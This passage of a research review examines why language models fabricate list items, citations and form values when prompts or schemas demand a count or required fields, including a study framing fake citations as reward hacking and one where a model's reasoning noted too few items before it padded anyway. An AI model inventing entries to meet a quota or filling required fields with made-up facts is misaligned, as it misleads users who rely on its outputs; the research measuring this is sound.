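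Another possibility was *long context*, where the model might become less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account. To test this, the researchers asked for a biography in two parts and scored only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first part covered early life or personal life and varied in length. When the early-life part grew from about 100 words to about 400, precision in the career part fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first part covered personal life instead, precision rose by a similar amount.

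That left *facts exhaustion*, meaning that the model states its most reliable knowledge first and then has to use details it is less sure of. If this is right, 400 words on one topic should be less accurate than 400 words divided between two, because the model has to go further into each topic. The researchers compared these two cases, keeping the total number of words on each topic equal:

- For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both.
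- For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% with one topic and 85.4% with both.

The remaining pair, personal life and career, gave a similar result. If the first 200 words on a topic are as accurate as a 200-word section, the next 200 were about 84% accurate in the first comparison and about 80% accurate for early life and personal life.

This is good evidence that going deeper into a topic lowers precision even when the total length stays the same. It is less clear that the model had run out of knowledge. There is less information online about a person's childhood than about their career, so the checker may also have failed to confirm some true details. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the model's knowledge directly.

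One of their examples doesn't fit the exhaustion explanation neatly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version wrongly gave the year as 2009. Since the shorter answer had a different date, the model presumably had some knowledge of when he took office. The longer version also added praise for his commitment to justice and fairness and the respect it earned him, the prose equivalent of weak list items.

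### Running out of facts and meeting a number

Suppose a model can reliably recall seven albums by a musician. If the prompt asks for five, all five are likely to be right. If it asks for ten, the model has to guess the last three, and might give the title of a single or an album by somebody else. If it asks for fifteen, the model has to guess eight. The padding would therefore come at the end of the list, after the model has run out of albums it can recall.

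Running out of real albums explains why an eighth album is likely to be wrong, but not why the model lists one at all. A model that detected it had run out could stop at seven and say so. Something else has to keep the list going, such as an attempt to reach the requested number, acceptance of the false premise that enough albums exist, or a tendency to write long lists.

If errors begin because the model has run out of facts to recall, the point where they start should depend on how much it can recall about the subject, and should stay at around the seventh album whether the user requests ten or fifteen. The length of the list should change with the requested number if the model is following that instruction. A paired experiment like Barali and Paudel's could measure both. It could also include questions the model can answer in full, where gaps in recall couldn't explain any padding. Lists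 taken from a document offer a similar check because the document supplies every item.

Zhao and colleagues varied a word target rather than an item count. A model can reach 500 words by explaining a fact at greater length or adding general praise, but it can only list ten albums by naming ten. An item count may therefore lead a model to invent facts sooner than a word target does, though their experiment didn't test this. They also tested only GPT-4o, so their results may not hold for other models.

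Newer models can still run out of correct items quickly. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked open models to list every member of well-defined sets, with a median of 12 members, from sources such as textbooks and official websites. F1 scores ranged from 5.3% to 36.9%, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring highest. Models answering from memory without extended reasoning scored similarly low on Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's benchmark.

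A model that can't produce more correct answers may still have some stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but fails to recall. Unlearned facts become much rarer as models grow, but even the most capable models still fail to recall some facts they learned. Models recall some facts only when they reason before answering. Extra reasoning might therefore fill some of the later places in a long list with true answers, if enough exist.

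### Requests for citations

The closest tests on newer models involve references to published work. As with the trivia lists, the model has to recall each item from memory, and a wrong one can look as convincing as a right one.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields. When prompts covered the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The fabricated references in this study therefore came from asking for references. Naser did not vary the number requested, so the study does not show whether asking for a particular number contributed.

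The headline fabrication rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they are probably too high because they count near matches to real references as fabricated. Naser had 75 near matches checked with a web search, and 71 were real. Counting near matches as real lowers the range to 9.3% to 23.8%.

Two of Naser's other results fit the idea that models first list references they recall reliably and then guess. All ten models fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, which appears more often in training data. When Naser ran the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once.

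*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to testing a quota. The study put 900 questions to twelve versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. A third had no true citation to find. Each model answered every question under four prompts: one with no further instruction, one asking for at least two citations, one asking for a longer answer, and one saying that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.

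| Prompt | Answers with any citation | Citations per answer | Citations per answer that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 67.7% | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| At least two citations | 66.6% | 1.48 | 2.2 |
| Longer answer | 70.2% | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty allowed | 31.9% | 0.46 | 1.4 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that the models responded to the number requested. Asking for at least two citations raised the average among answers with citations from 1.3 to 2.2, just over the minimum, but did not increase the share of answers that had any.

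Among models with instruction tuning or later stages of training, the share of answers with at least one citation that was fake or didn't support its claim also rose, from 34.2% to 73.7%. Under the scoring procedure Naboulsi had registered in advance, before correcting some doubtful verdicts, it rose from 31.7% to 57.2%. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

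An answer with more citations is more likely to contain a fake one, even if each citation is as reliable as before. If every citation had a 35% chance of being fake, going from one to two would raise the share of answers with a fake from 35% to 58%. The increase may therefore come largely from the extra citations rather than from a decline in their quality, though either way someone has more fakes to remove.

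The same request for citations lowered the fabrication rate in the three original base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models rarely cite anything (only 5.3% of the answers from OLMo 2's base model had a citation), so this drop isn't evidence of caution. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for citations.

The prompt introduced the number and the request for citations together. The study tested no prompt requesting "some citations", or one or five, so it can't show how much of the effect came from "at least two".

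Newer models may also list more items even when the prompt doesn't ask for more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares references that older and newer models wrote while working on research-level mathematics without internet access. The share of fake references rose from 10.2% with DeepSeek R1 to 20.1% with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but fell from 22.2% with Qwen3 235B to 14.7% with Qwen3.5 397B. The number of fake references per answer rose in both cases because the newer models cited much more. The researchers suspect that these models learned to cite while using a search tool and keep citing without one.

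## Lists taken from a document: minimum counts in extraction

When a model extracts a list from a document, gaps in its memory can't explain any padding. Barali and Paudel used this setting to test whether a minimum list length causes padding. They know of no earlier study that varied a schema's minimum relative to the number of true items in real documents.

According to dottxt's *bounded arrays*, a model that chooses the length of a list will sometimes return an empty one, which breaks software that expects at least one item. Setting a minimum number of items prevents that failure, but the minimum also applies to documents that have nothing to list.

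### Documents, answer lists and models

The true counts came from the study's 558 annotated documents. The main comparison used one schema with no minimum and another that stated a minimum of three or five but did not enforce it.

An AI assistant running Claude Opus 5.5 helped prepare the answer lists by applying the researchers' counting rules to 1,446 candidate lists, and one of the researchers checked every decision by hand. Because of Claude's role, the researchers tested no Claude models.

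Each researcher then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One matched the listed number on 35 documents (87.5%) and the other on 38 (95%), which passed the 85% threshold they had set beforehand. They had matched on only 72.5% and 65.0% in an earlier round, which used one-line definitions of each kind of item, so they wrote fuller ones. The final check shows that two people who know the rules can usually apply them consistently, though other people might reasonably choose different rules.

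After a pilot on 60 of the documents, Barali and Paudel publicly registered a plan for the full experiment. The plan specified five main comparisons and the statistical test for each, so they could not try many comparisons and present only the most striking as their main result.

The researchers ran eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. These models ranged from 0.8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Seven ran without extended reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b ran at its low setting because its reasoning can't be turned off. The researchers ran six more open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on hosted services. They report those results separately, partly because they could not fix the exact version of a hosted model.

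### The effect of a shown minimum

Among lists from documents with too few items, 55.4% had more entries than the true count when the schema showed a minimum, compared with 34.5% when it gave no number. The minimum added an average of 0.62 entries per list (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.78). Without the pilot documents, which could have influenced the plan, the average increase was 0.66.

An average of 0.62 understates how often the lists changed. The share with exactly *k* entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%, while the share with fewer fell from 70.0% to 37.1%. The share with more than *k* hardly changed. So the main change was that many short lists grew to exactly the minimum.

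The added entries were not true items that the models had overlooked. Models left out 18.2% of the true items when the schema showed a minimum and 17.0% when it did not.

About a third of the lists were too long even without a minimum, which raises the question of whether padding is mainly a problem for models that extract badly. In an analysis they added later, Barali and Paudel looked only at the 2,275 model-document pairs where the list had exactly the right number of entries when the schema gave no number. When the schema gave a minimum, 35.2% of these lists were too long, compared with only 5.0% when it gave a maximum of the same size. Some of the increase under the minimum could be chance, since any change to a prompt can alter a list, but the minimum itself probably accounts for most of it.

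Raising the minimum from three to five added another 0.61 entries on documents with at most two items, or about 0.3 for each extra slot. Qwen3.5-27B added 1.20 entries, more than half of the two extra slots. The documents and the models' knowledge were the same in both runs, so the models must have been responding to the higher minimum.

### Differences between models

The table gives the results for documents with too few items. The last three columns show the share of lists with more entries than the true count.

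| Model | Entries added by a shown minimum | No number | Shown minimum | Enforced minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.59 | 30.9% | 24.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.60 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.62 | 26.3% | 44.8% | 92.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.30 | 50.2% | 67.7% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.87 | 33.9% | 64.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.24 | 23.1% | 60.9% | 91.6% |
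| Gemma 4 31B | 1.68 | 14.4% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.26 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 95.6% |

Six of the eight models, all but the two smallest, clearly lengthened their lists. Qwen3.5-2B also added entries on average, but its lists varied so much in length that the confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 1.72. The negative figure for Qwen3.5-0.8B reflects its many unreadable answers. Without that model, the average effect rises from 0.62 entries to 0.80 and over-count from 35.0% to 59.8%, so the headline result somewhat understates the effect for models that can reliably return a readable list.

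Models that were accurate without a minimum could still pad their lists when given one. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B usually listed the right number of items when the schema set no minimum. Gemma had the lowest over-count in that condition, but it added the most entries when the schema included a minimum. Qwen followed the same pattern.

Over-count rose by 15.6 points for Olmo 3.1 32B and 17.5 points for Ministral 3 14B, although both look more resistant when judged by length alone. Both models often wrote very long lists when the schema gave no number, and the minimum shortened some of these and lengthened shorter ones. For Ministral, the share of lists with more than *k* entries fell from 24.5% to 17.5%, and the share with exactly *k* rose from 7.5% to 40.4%.

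The six additional hosted models all padded more than most of the eight. Showing them a minimum added between 0.94 entries for gpt-oss-120b and 2.39 for DeepSeek V3.2. To check whether the hosting software was responsible, the researchers ran three of the eight models in both setups. The effect differed by at most 0.04 entries, so the hosting software probably explains little of the extra padding. Several of the hosted models are much larger than any of the eight, so padding is unlikely to be only a weakness of small models.

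### Differences between documents

The effect also depended on what the prompt asked for:

| Document | Items to list | Entries added by a shown minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | skills and duties | 1.54 |
| Receipt | purchases | 1.01 |
| Email | requests | 0.90 |
| Job advertisement | tools and fields of knowledge | 0.76 |
| Novel | direct speech | 0.61 |
| Medical case report | medications | 0.28 |
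| Product or service review | features the reviewer judged | 0.28 |
| Meeting | tasks a participant will do afterwards | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia sentence | people | 0.07 |

Over-count rose for every kind of document, by between 6.5 and 31.2 points. Lists of skills from job advertisements, where the true count is least certain, grew the most in length. Some of those extra entries may be skills the answer lists should have included.

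That objection is weak for receipts. The counting rules did not change the original count for any of the 55 receipts, yet the over-count on receipts rose by 31.2 points, the largest rise of any set. Lists taken from receipts may be easy to pad because receipts contain many lines that look like purchases, including totals and discounts.

A single Wikipedia sentence contains much less text that could pass for a person's name. When the schema required five people and the sentence named two, Qwen3.5-2B listed both, added the "Romanian Writers' Society (SSR)", and stopped at three. The short source might explain why the effect is smallest in this set, although the researchers did not test that.

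### Evidence that forced slots cause the padding

When documents contained enough items, showing a minimum made lists 0.15 entries shorter on average. Across minimums of three and five, the effect on list length was 0.93 entries greater for documents with too few items than for those with enough. This difference was 0.54 entries at a minimum of three and 1.57 at a minimum of five.

Setting a maximum, which doesn't require the model to list any particular number of items, left over-count almost unchanged at 35.7%. Together, these results suggest that simply including a number in the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

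The remaining control used a minimum of one entry on 105 documents with nothing to list. When the schema gave no number, 34.9% of answers were wrong because they contained at least one entry. Showing the minimum raised this share to 42.3%, and enforcing it raised the share to 82.4%.

The rise from showing a minimum of one was modest and varied by model. It was 20.0 points for gpt-oss-20b, 15.2 for Gemma 4 31B, and about seven each for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. For the other four models, it was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Enforcing the minimum had a much larger effect, so a developer who does this to avoid empty lists will often get a false entry where an empty list would have been correct.

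### When software enforces the minimum

Software enforces a minimum count through constrained decoding, a technique that *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested. After the first of three required entries, for example, the software allows a comma but blocks the bracket that would close the list. It does not check whether the entries are true.

When the software enforced a minimum of three or five items, 90.1% of lists from documents with too few items exceeded the true count. This is partly because the software left only 0.6% of lists shorter than the minimum, so a model could avoid padding only by using placeholders or repeats. The difference between 55.4% and 90.1% therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how much the models' own tendency to pad increased. About 4% of answers flagged the shortage, and 5.7% reached the minimum without flagging it or exceeding the true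 count.

When the models couldn't leave a slot out, they seldom wrote "none found" or anything like it unless the prompt suggested it. The software would have accepted that entry. Even gpt-oss-20b, which did best, padded 71.8% of its lists.

Enforcing a minimum also appears to help models find true items. The share they left out fell from 17.0% with no number to 8.6%, mostly because enforcement put Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers into a form that the scoring program could read. The average for the other seven models fell from 9.9% to 7.6%. One of them, Ministral 3 14B, left out more true items under enforcement, so longer lists did not reliably improve coverage.

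Developers can't always enforce a minimum count. Amazon Bedrock, one of the hosted services in the experiment, could not enforce a minimum above one. In a comparison based on software and documentation from around the end of 2024, Geng and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's nor Google's service supported limits on list length.

The model may still see a limit that the service can't enforce. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a tool that removes unsupported limits from the schema and writes them into the field's description. Its examples are limits on numbers and text length. If a tool handled a list minimum this way, the minimum would be shown to the model, so a developer who meant to write a rule for the software could unintentionally give the model a target.

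### What the padding consists of

Barali and Paudel used a matching program to classify each extra entry, meaning one that did not match a separate true item. When the prompt showed a minimum, the program classified 62.9% of extra entries as grounded padding, 29.5% as invented, and 7.5% as parts of a true item that the model had split. The program was least reliable at identifying invented entries. After correcting for its errors with their own hand labels, the researchers estimated that 23.4% were invented.

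Even the corrected figure probably overstates how much the larger models invent, because it weights every extra entry equally and the two smallest models wrote about half of them. Qwen3.5-2B exceeded the true count by an average of 9.56 entries per list, compared with 1.56 to 2.35 for the six larger models. Among the hosted models, 5.6% of extra entries were invented.

The mix was different under an enforced minimum, where 79.6% of extra entries were grounded and 9.9% were invented. Enforcement may have made the models copy more. But Qwen3.5-2B also wrote much shorter lists under enforcement, with an average surplus of 4.65, so the mix may have changed because that model contributed a smaller share of the extra entries.

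The researchers used a fixed rule to pick one padded list from each set as an example, so that they could not choose the worst ones. In one case, Gemma 4 31B had to list at least five tools or fields of knowledge from a job advertisement, leaving out abilities. The advertisement contained only two, and the model added "management experience", "communication skills" and "collaboration skills". Olmo 3.1 32B made the opposite mistake when it was asked for skills and told to leave out tools.

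Another list came from a meeting about the design of a remote control. The only task in the answer list was to find out whether a kinetic power source could supply enough energy. Olmo 3.1 32B listed that task, rephrased part of it as a second task, and added a third about collecting pictures of device cases. Somebody who received this list might do the third task, because it concerns something the group discussed.

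Checking entries against the source catches only some of this padding. When the model was shown a minimum, 46.6% of the extra entries appeared word for word in the document, ignoring differences in capital letters, quotation marks and spacing. Across all the prompts, only 0.6% of invented entries passed the check, but about two-thirds of the padding drawn from the document did. Some of that padding failed because the model had reworded the text, so a program searching for exact matches would treat it as invented.

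Only 80.6% of the entries that matched true items passed the check, so deleting every entry that failed would remove about a fifth of the correct ones. The check is especially unsuitable for lists of meeting tasks, because the prompt asks for short summaries and a correct entry need not copy the transcript.

### Models that noticed the shortage

Padding could be unintentional if the model wrongly concludes that it has found enough items. A smaller test with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, makes this less likely for at least one model.

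Qwen3.5-9B padded much more when it reasoned first. When the prompt stated a minimum, the share of its lists with more entries than the true count rose from 43–47% to 81–83% across three repeated runs. Gemma 4 31B changed less, from 61.8% to 66.1%, and the minimum did not add more entries with reasoning than without it. Kimi K3 rose from 91.7% to 97.5% on the pilot documents, but its two runs also allowed different amounts of randomness, so reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

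The researchers searched the written reasoning for phrases that acknowledged a shortage. They found one in 88–89% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B padded its answer. The figure was 59.2% for Gemma and 29.6% for Kimi K3. They did not read the reasoning by hand, and a phrase search can match a sentence that means something else or miss an unusual wording. If the search is even roughly accurate for Qwen3.5-9B, then when that model padded a list, its reasoning had usually acknowledged that the document had too few items.

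### Errors in extraction without a minimum

Models copy the wrong text even when the prompt doesn't ask for a certain number of items. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, examined these errors using 315 reports on computer intrusions. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had to extract the groups responsible, the software vulnerabilities and the methods of attack from the reports.

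Both models found most of the right answers but also listed many wrong ones. On the test reports, recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 and precision from 0.06 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, although the answer list never had more than two.

To find out what the wrong answers were, Qian sampled 360 entries and had two other AI models label them, with a third to settle disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent all the entries, Qian estimated that:

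- 65.6% were background mentions, which appear in the report but have nothing to do with the incident it describes
- 19.9% were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer list, which covers only the main groups, vulnerabilities and methods
- 1.2% had no support in the report

Qian describes these as shares of the false positives (entries that the scoring counts as wrong), but the categories add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of entries that matched the answer list. Leaving those out would raise the share of background mentions to about 75% and the unsupported share to 1.4%. Invention was rare either way, though the true rate may be higher because the program that looked for support in the text was deliberately lenient. People have not yet checked the AI models' labels.

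An older study, *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern across different tasks. A later version of the paper tested GPT-4 and sorted its errors on four tasks, including finding names in news articles and opinions in product reviews. GPT-4 gave 923 answers that were in the text but not in the answer lists, and 38 that were not in the text.

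Han and colleagues thought the large number of unlisted answers might be a sign of poor annotation. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may have been correct items that the annotators had missed. This is less of a concern for Barali and Paudel's answer lists, because only 5 of the 400 entries they labelled by hand were correct items missing from the lists.

These studies help explain why a minimum produces so much grounded padding. Models already tend to copy related text that doesn't belong in the list. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, 64.6% of the extra entries were grounded when the schema gave no number. A minimum adds more errors of the same kind, so a reader can't tell from a stray sentence alone whether the minimum caused it.

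### How often schemas set a minimum

In the JSONSchemaBench collection, 7.7% of schemas require at least one entry in some list, which is about 15% of the schemas that contain any list. Minimums are much more common in large schemas, which have more lists that could carry one. Among schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, 36.0% of those with more than 500 fields set a minimum, compared with 1.8% of those with fewer than ten. None of the 1,707 schemas for function calls, which let a model operate other software, set such a minimum.

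Many of the schemas in the collection have little to do with documents. Geng and colleagues gathered them from sources such as software configuration files and systems that record user activity. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often developers set minimums for extraction.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It draws on records of a web extraction tool and contains 25,453 different schemas that users applied to real pages in 2025. Barali and Paudel modelled some of their prompts on this collection, but they counted minimums only in JSONSchemaBench.

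Only 0.3% of the JSONSchemaBench schemas set a minimum of two or more, so the test with empty documents and a minimum of one is closer to normal use than the tests with three and five items. How often the empty case comes up depends on the type of document. A receipt will rarely have no purchases to extract, but many emails contain no requests.

### Models and lists not tested

Every entry in the experiment was a single piece of text, but many real schemas ask for records with several fields, such as a product with its price and quantity. To pad a list of products, a model would have to fill every required field, and the document might not contain a price for something that isn't a product. The model could then invent more than these results suggest.

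The most important limit is that Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, which companies offer only through their own products or paid services. In practice, people use closed models for much of their extraction work. GPT-4o-mini alone handled 87.4% of the requests in the records Brach and colleagues collected.

Closed models may pad less. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 invented content for a list with a minimum length in only 3 of 20 trials. But the call had no transcript, so the model had no complaints to copy, and copying was the main form of padding in Barali and Paudel's results. Closed models do copy irrelevant text in other settings. Qian also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol without a minimum, and 99.7% of the vulnerabilities it wrongly listed appeared somewhere in the report.

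Barali and Paudel suggest testing closed models next. Showing a model a minimum count requires no control over how it picks its tokens, so anyone with paid access could run the main comparison on the same documents.

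## Required fields when there is nothing to report

When a document contains nothing of the kind requested, *n* = 0 and every entry or value a form requires is a forced slot. Usman tested this case on nine open-weight models and four closed ones. Barali and Paudel's experiment did not include closed models.

### The inputs and the three answer formats

Usman wrote two sets of inputs that did not contain the answer to the question. The first was forty social media posts on subjects such as health claims, finance and parenting. The posts came with engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the model had to describe how people were reacting. The second was twenty support tickets like the one described earlier, which gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts but no transcript of the customer's call.

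The model answered the same question about each input in three formats:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **A form with an escape option:** the model could choose "insufficient_evidence" in fields with fixed choices, and null (JSON's marker for an empty value) in lists and text fields.
- **A form with required fields:** the model had to pick a category for the overall mood, fill a list with a minimum length, and supply a representative quotation, with no escape option.

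In the main test the forms appeared only in the prompt, so a model could still ignore them.

A program scored the forms. Because the inputs held no evidence, it could count any definite value as invented. Prose has no fields to check, so a language model judged those answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. Usman reports two rates:

- The *Coerced Fabrication Rate* is the share of answers to the required form that give a definite value for something the input does not show.
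- The *Escape Utilization Rate* is 100% minus the share of answers to the escape form that do the same. Under this definition, a model that refused to fill in the form would also raise its rate.

As a control, Usman added the missing transcript to the tickets. All four closed models then filled in every required field correctly, so general caution does not explain their refusals without the transcript.

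### Results for thirteen models

The table shows what share of the answers about the posts contained invented reactions. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials with each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
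| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Ten of the thirteen models invented reactions every time the form required them. GPT-5.5 changed the most, inventing a reaction in one of its forty prose answers, in none of the forms with an escape option, and in all forty of the forms without one. In one answer, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern on the tickets, with 0% in prose, 0% with an escape option and 100% with required fields.

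### Whether the form causes the invention

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, and the evidence for GPT-5.5 is good. The most useful comparison is between the two forms, since both use JSON and the same program scored both. The rise from 0% to 100% therefore probably comes from removing the honest option, not from using JSON.

The other models give much less support. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much. The average for all nine rose from 91% in prose to 100% with required fields. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase, from 65% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 55% in prose to zero with required fields because it refused to fill in the form.

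The evidence for a clean switch from honesty to invention therefore comes mainly from GPT-5.5. Usman accessed that model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which may add its own instructions. Usman could not see any such instructions but expects that they would have weakened the effect.

The high rates in prose may be partly due to the wording of the question. Asking how people are reacting implies that there are reactions to describe, much as the trivia prompts implied that 25 planets exist.

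A model with no source data can also invent a list when the user hasn't asked for a fixed number of items. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, studied a travel assistant that searches for flights. In one version of the system, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write the table of results itself. It never made up a whole table when it had received the search results. In 31 turns where a search had failed and the model had no flight data, it wrote made-up tables averaging between 1.4 and 2.1 rows. An early version of the prompt had encouraged this, but 19 of those turns came after Hoang fixed the prompt. Hoang did not test whether requiring a minimum number of rows would have made the invented tables longer.

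A form can also repeat an omission the model makes in prose. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a database query had never returned. Each log ended with a question that depended on the missing data. The model had to answer in prose and then add a structured record with a section for listing unresolved items or declaring that there were none. In 70 of the 100 records in one run and 71 in the other, the model declared that nothing was unresolved.

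In the second run, a judge model found that 70 of the prose answers didn't mention the missing data, and neither did the records attached to them. All 30 records that mentioned it were attached to prose that also mentioned it. The model wrote the prose first, so it may have copied its own answer into the record. Still, providing a field for missing data was not enough to make the model report it.

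### Whether models use an escape option

The Escape Utilization Rate on the posts was 100% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Claude Opus 4.8, 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of the nine open models rarely or never used the option, with rates from 0% to 8%, though Usman writes that all nine ignored it. The exception, Gemma 4 26B, invented reactions in 60% of these forms, compared with 88% of its prose answers, so the option seems to have helped.

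Usman also used constrained decoding to make five open models follow the form, so they could not refuse in prose. The models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape option, and all five did so in every trial with one. They never used the option for the mood, the themes or the representative reaction, the three fields that mattered. Usman reports 203 trials with the option available, but the results table accounts for only 200.

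The models did use the escape value 12 times in a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as evidence that they could produce the value but would not do so where it meant giving up an answer. That is a lot to infer from 12 cases, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used the escape value in any field. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a positive mood and three made-up themes may have little basis for rating controversy. Gemma 4 26B, the open model that had used the escape value most, was too large for Usman's hardware in this test.

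Small open models use escape options in some other tasks. When Barali and Paudel enforced a minimum of one item but allowed "N/A", only 30.0% of answers about empty documents listed anything.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) choose a software tool for each request in English or Korean. The decoding software allowed only the names of ten tools or "None". This restriction clearly lowered how often the models correctly chose "None" in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. They still did so for between 35.5% and 63.5% of the 200 requests that none of the tools suited.

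In both experiments, the prompt included instructions on when to use the escape option. Usman describes the option only as a value that the schema allowed, which may explain some of the difference.

Models can also use an escape option often but inconsistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two versions of GPT-5.4 fill in 17 fields about hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" meant that the summary explicitly ruled something out. "Not documented" was the most common answer in most fields, but three wordings of the same prompt often produced different answers.

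Most of this disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models were fairly consistent about whether a summary recorded a finding, but much less consistent about whether it ruled the finding out or never mentioned it. If a model writes "no" about something the summary never mentions, it has invented a negative finding. Murin had no human answers to compare with, so the study can't show how often that happened.

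### What the field types imply for list quotas

For the tickets, Usman scored each required field separately. GPT-5.5 invented:

- the customer's mood, chosen from fixed categories, in 20 of 20 tickets
- complaints, in a list with a minimum length, in 3 of 20
- a quotation from the customer, in none

Because one invented field counts against the whole answer, the mood field alone accounts for the 100% rate. It was also the most plausible invention. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" when the ticket showed high priority and three earlier contacts, which is a reasonable guess, though the form would record it as a fact. The results by field contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

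Usman's explanation is that a disclaimer fits in a text field but not in a fixed set of categories. This is consistent with the mood and the quotation. Usman also says that a disclaimer doesn't fit in a list with a minimum length, but a free-text list can hold an entry such as "no complaints available". Only 3 of the 20 lists contained an invented complaint, which is evidence against Usman's claim about lists. With so few trials, though, the true rate of invented complaints could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

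A model can therefore meet a minimum length without inventing anything, as long as the entries are free text and it writes a placeholder. Barali and Paudel's open models seldom wrote one unless the prompt offered it. A quota would be riskier in a list whose entries must come from a fixed set, such as "choose at least two causes from this menu", because a placeholder would not be a valid entry. Neither study reports testing such a list.

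The subject of the list probably matters too. GPT-5.5 rarely made up complaints for a silent customer, but it did list themes for the unseen replies to a post. A model can guess from a post what people might say about it, but it can tell little about what went wrong from a ticket's priority level. Usman does not report how often GPT-5.5 filled in the list of themes, so the size of this difference is unknown.

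PhantomFill also can't show how much of the made-up content came from asking for a fixed number of items, because the form with an escape option let the model leave the list empty but changed the other fields too.

### An instruction against the schema

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. Each model had ten trials with the required form. The instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma 4 model. Phi-4 went from inventing reactions every time to never inventing them, but it filled the form with nulls, which the form did not allow. Claude Opus 4.8 did not invent reactions with or without the instruction.

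Usman concludes that a schema outranks an instruction, because the same instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. But those two figures come from an earlier wording of the task. In the main test, the same six models invented reactions in an average of 57% of prose answers, so the earlier task must have differed in some way that matters. GPT-5.5 rarely invented reactions in prose even without the instruction. Ten trials are also too few to detect a small benefit, since a model that invents reactions in all ten could have a true rate as low as about 72%.

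### Claude models and refusals that break the form

The three Claude models behaved very differently on the posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, refused the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. But it invented reactions in 58% of the forms that offered an escape option, so it was more honest with the stricter form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in 90% of trials with either form.

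Claude Opus 4.8 did not use the required format in 39 of 53 trials. It invented reactions in about seven others and answered honestly in valid JSON in about seven, so roughly half of the answers that a program could read were invented. Honesty didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, so Usman attributes the differences between models to training, which the experiment did not vary.

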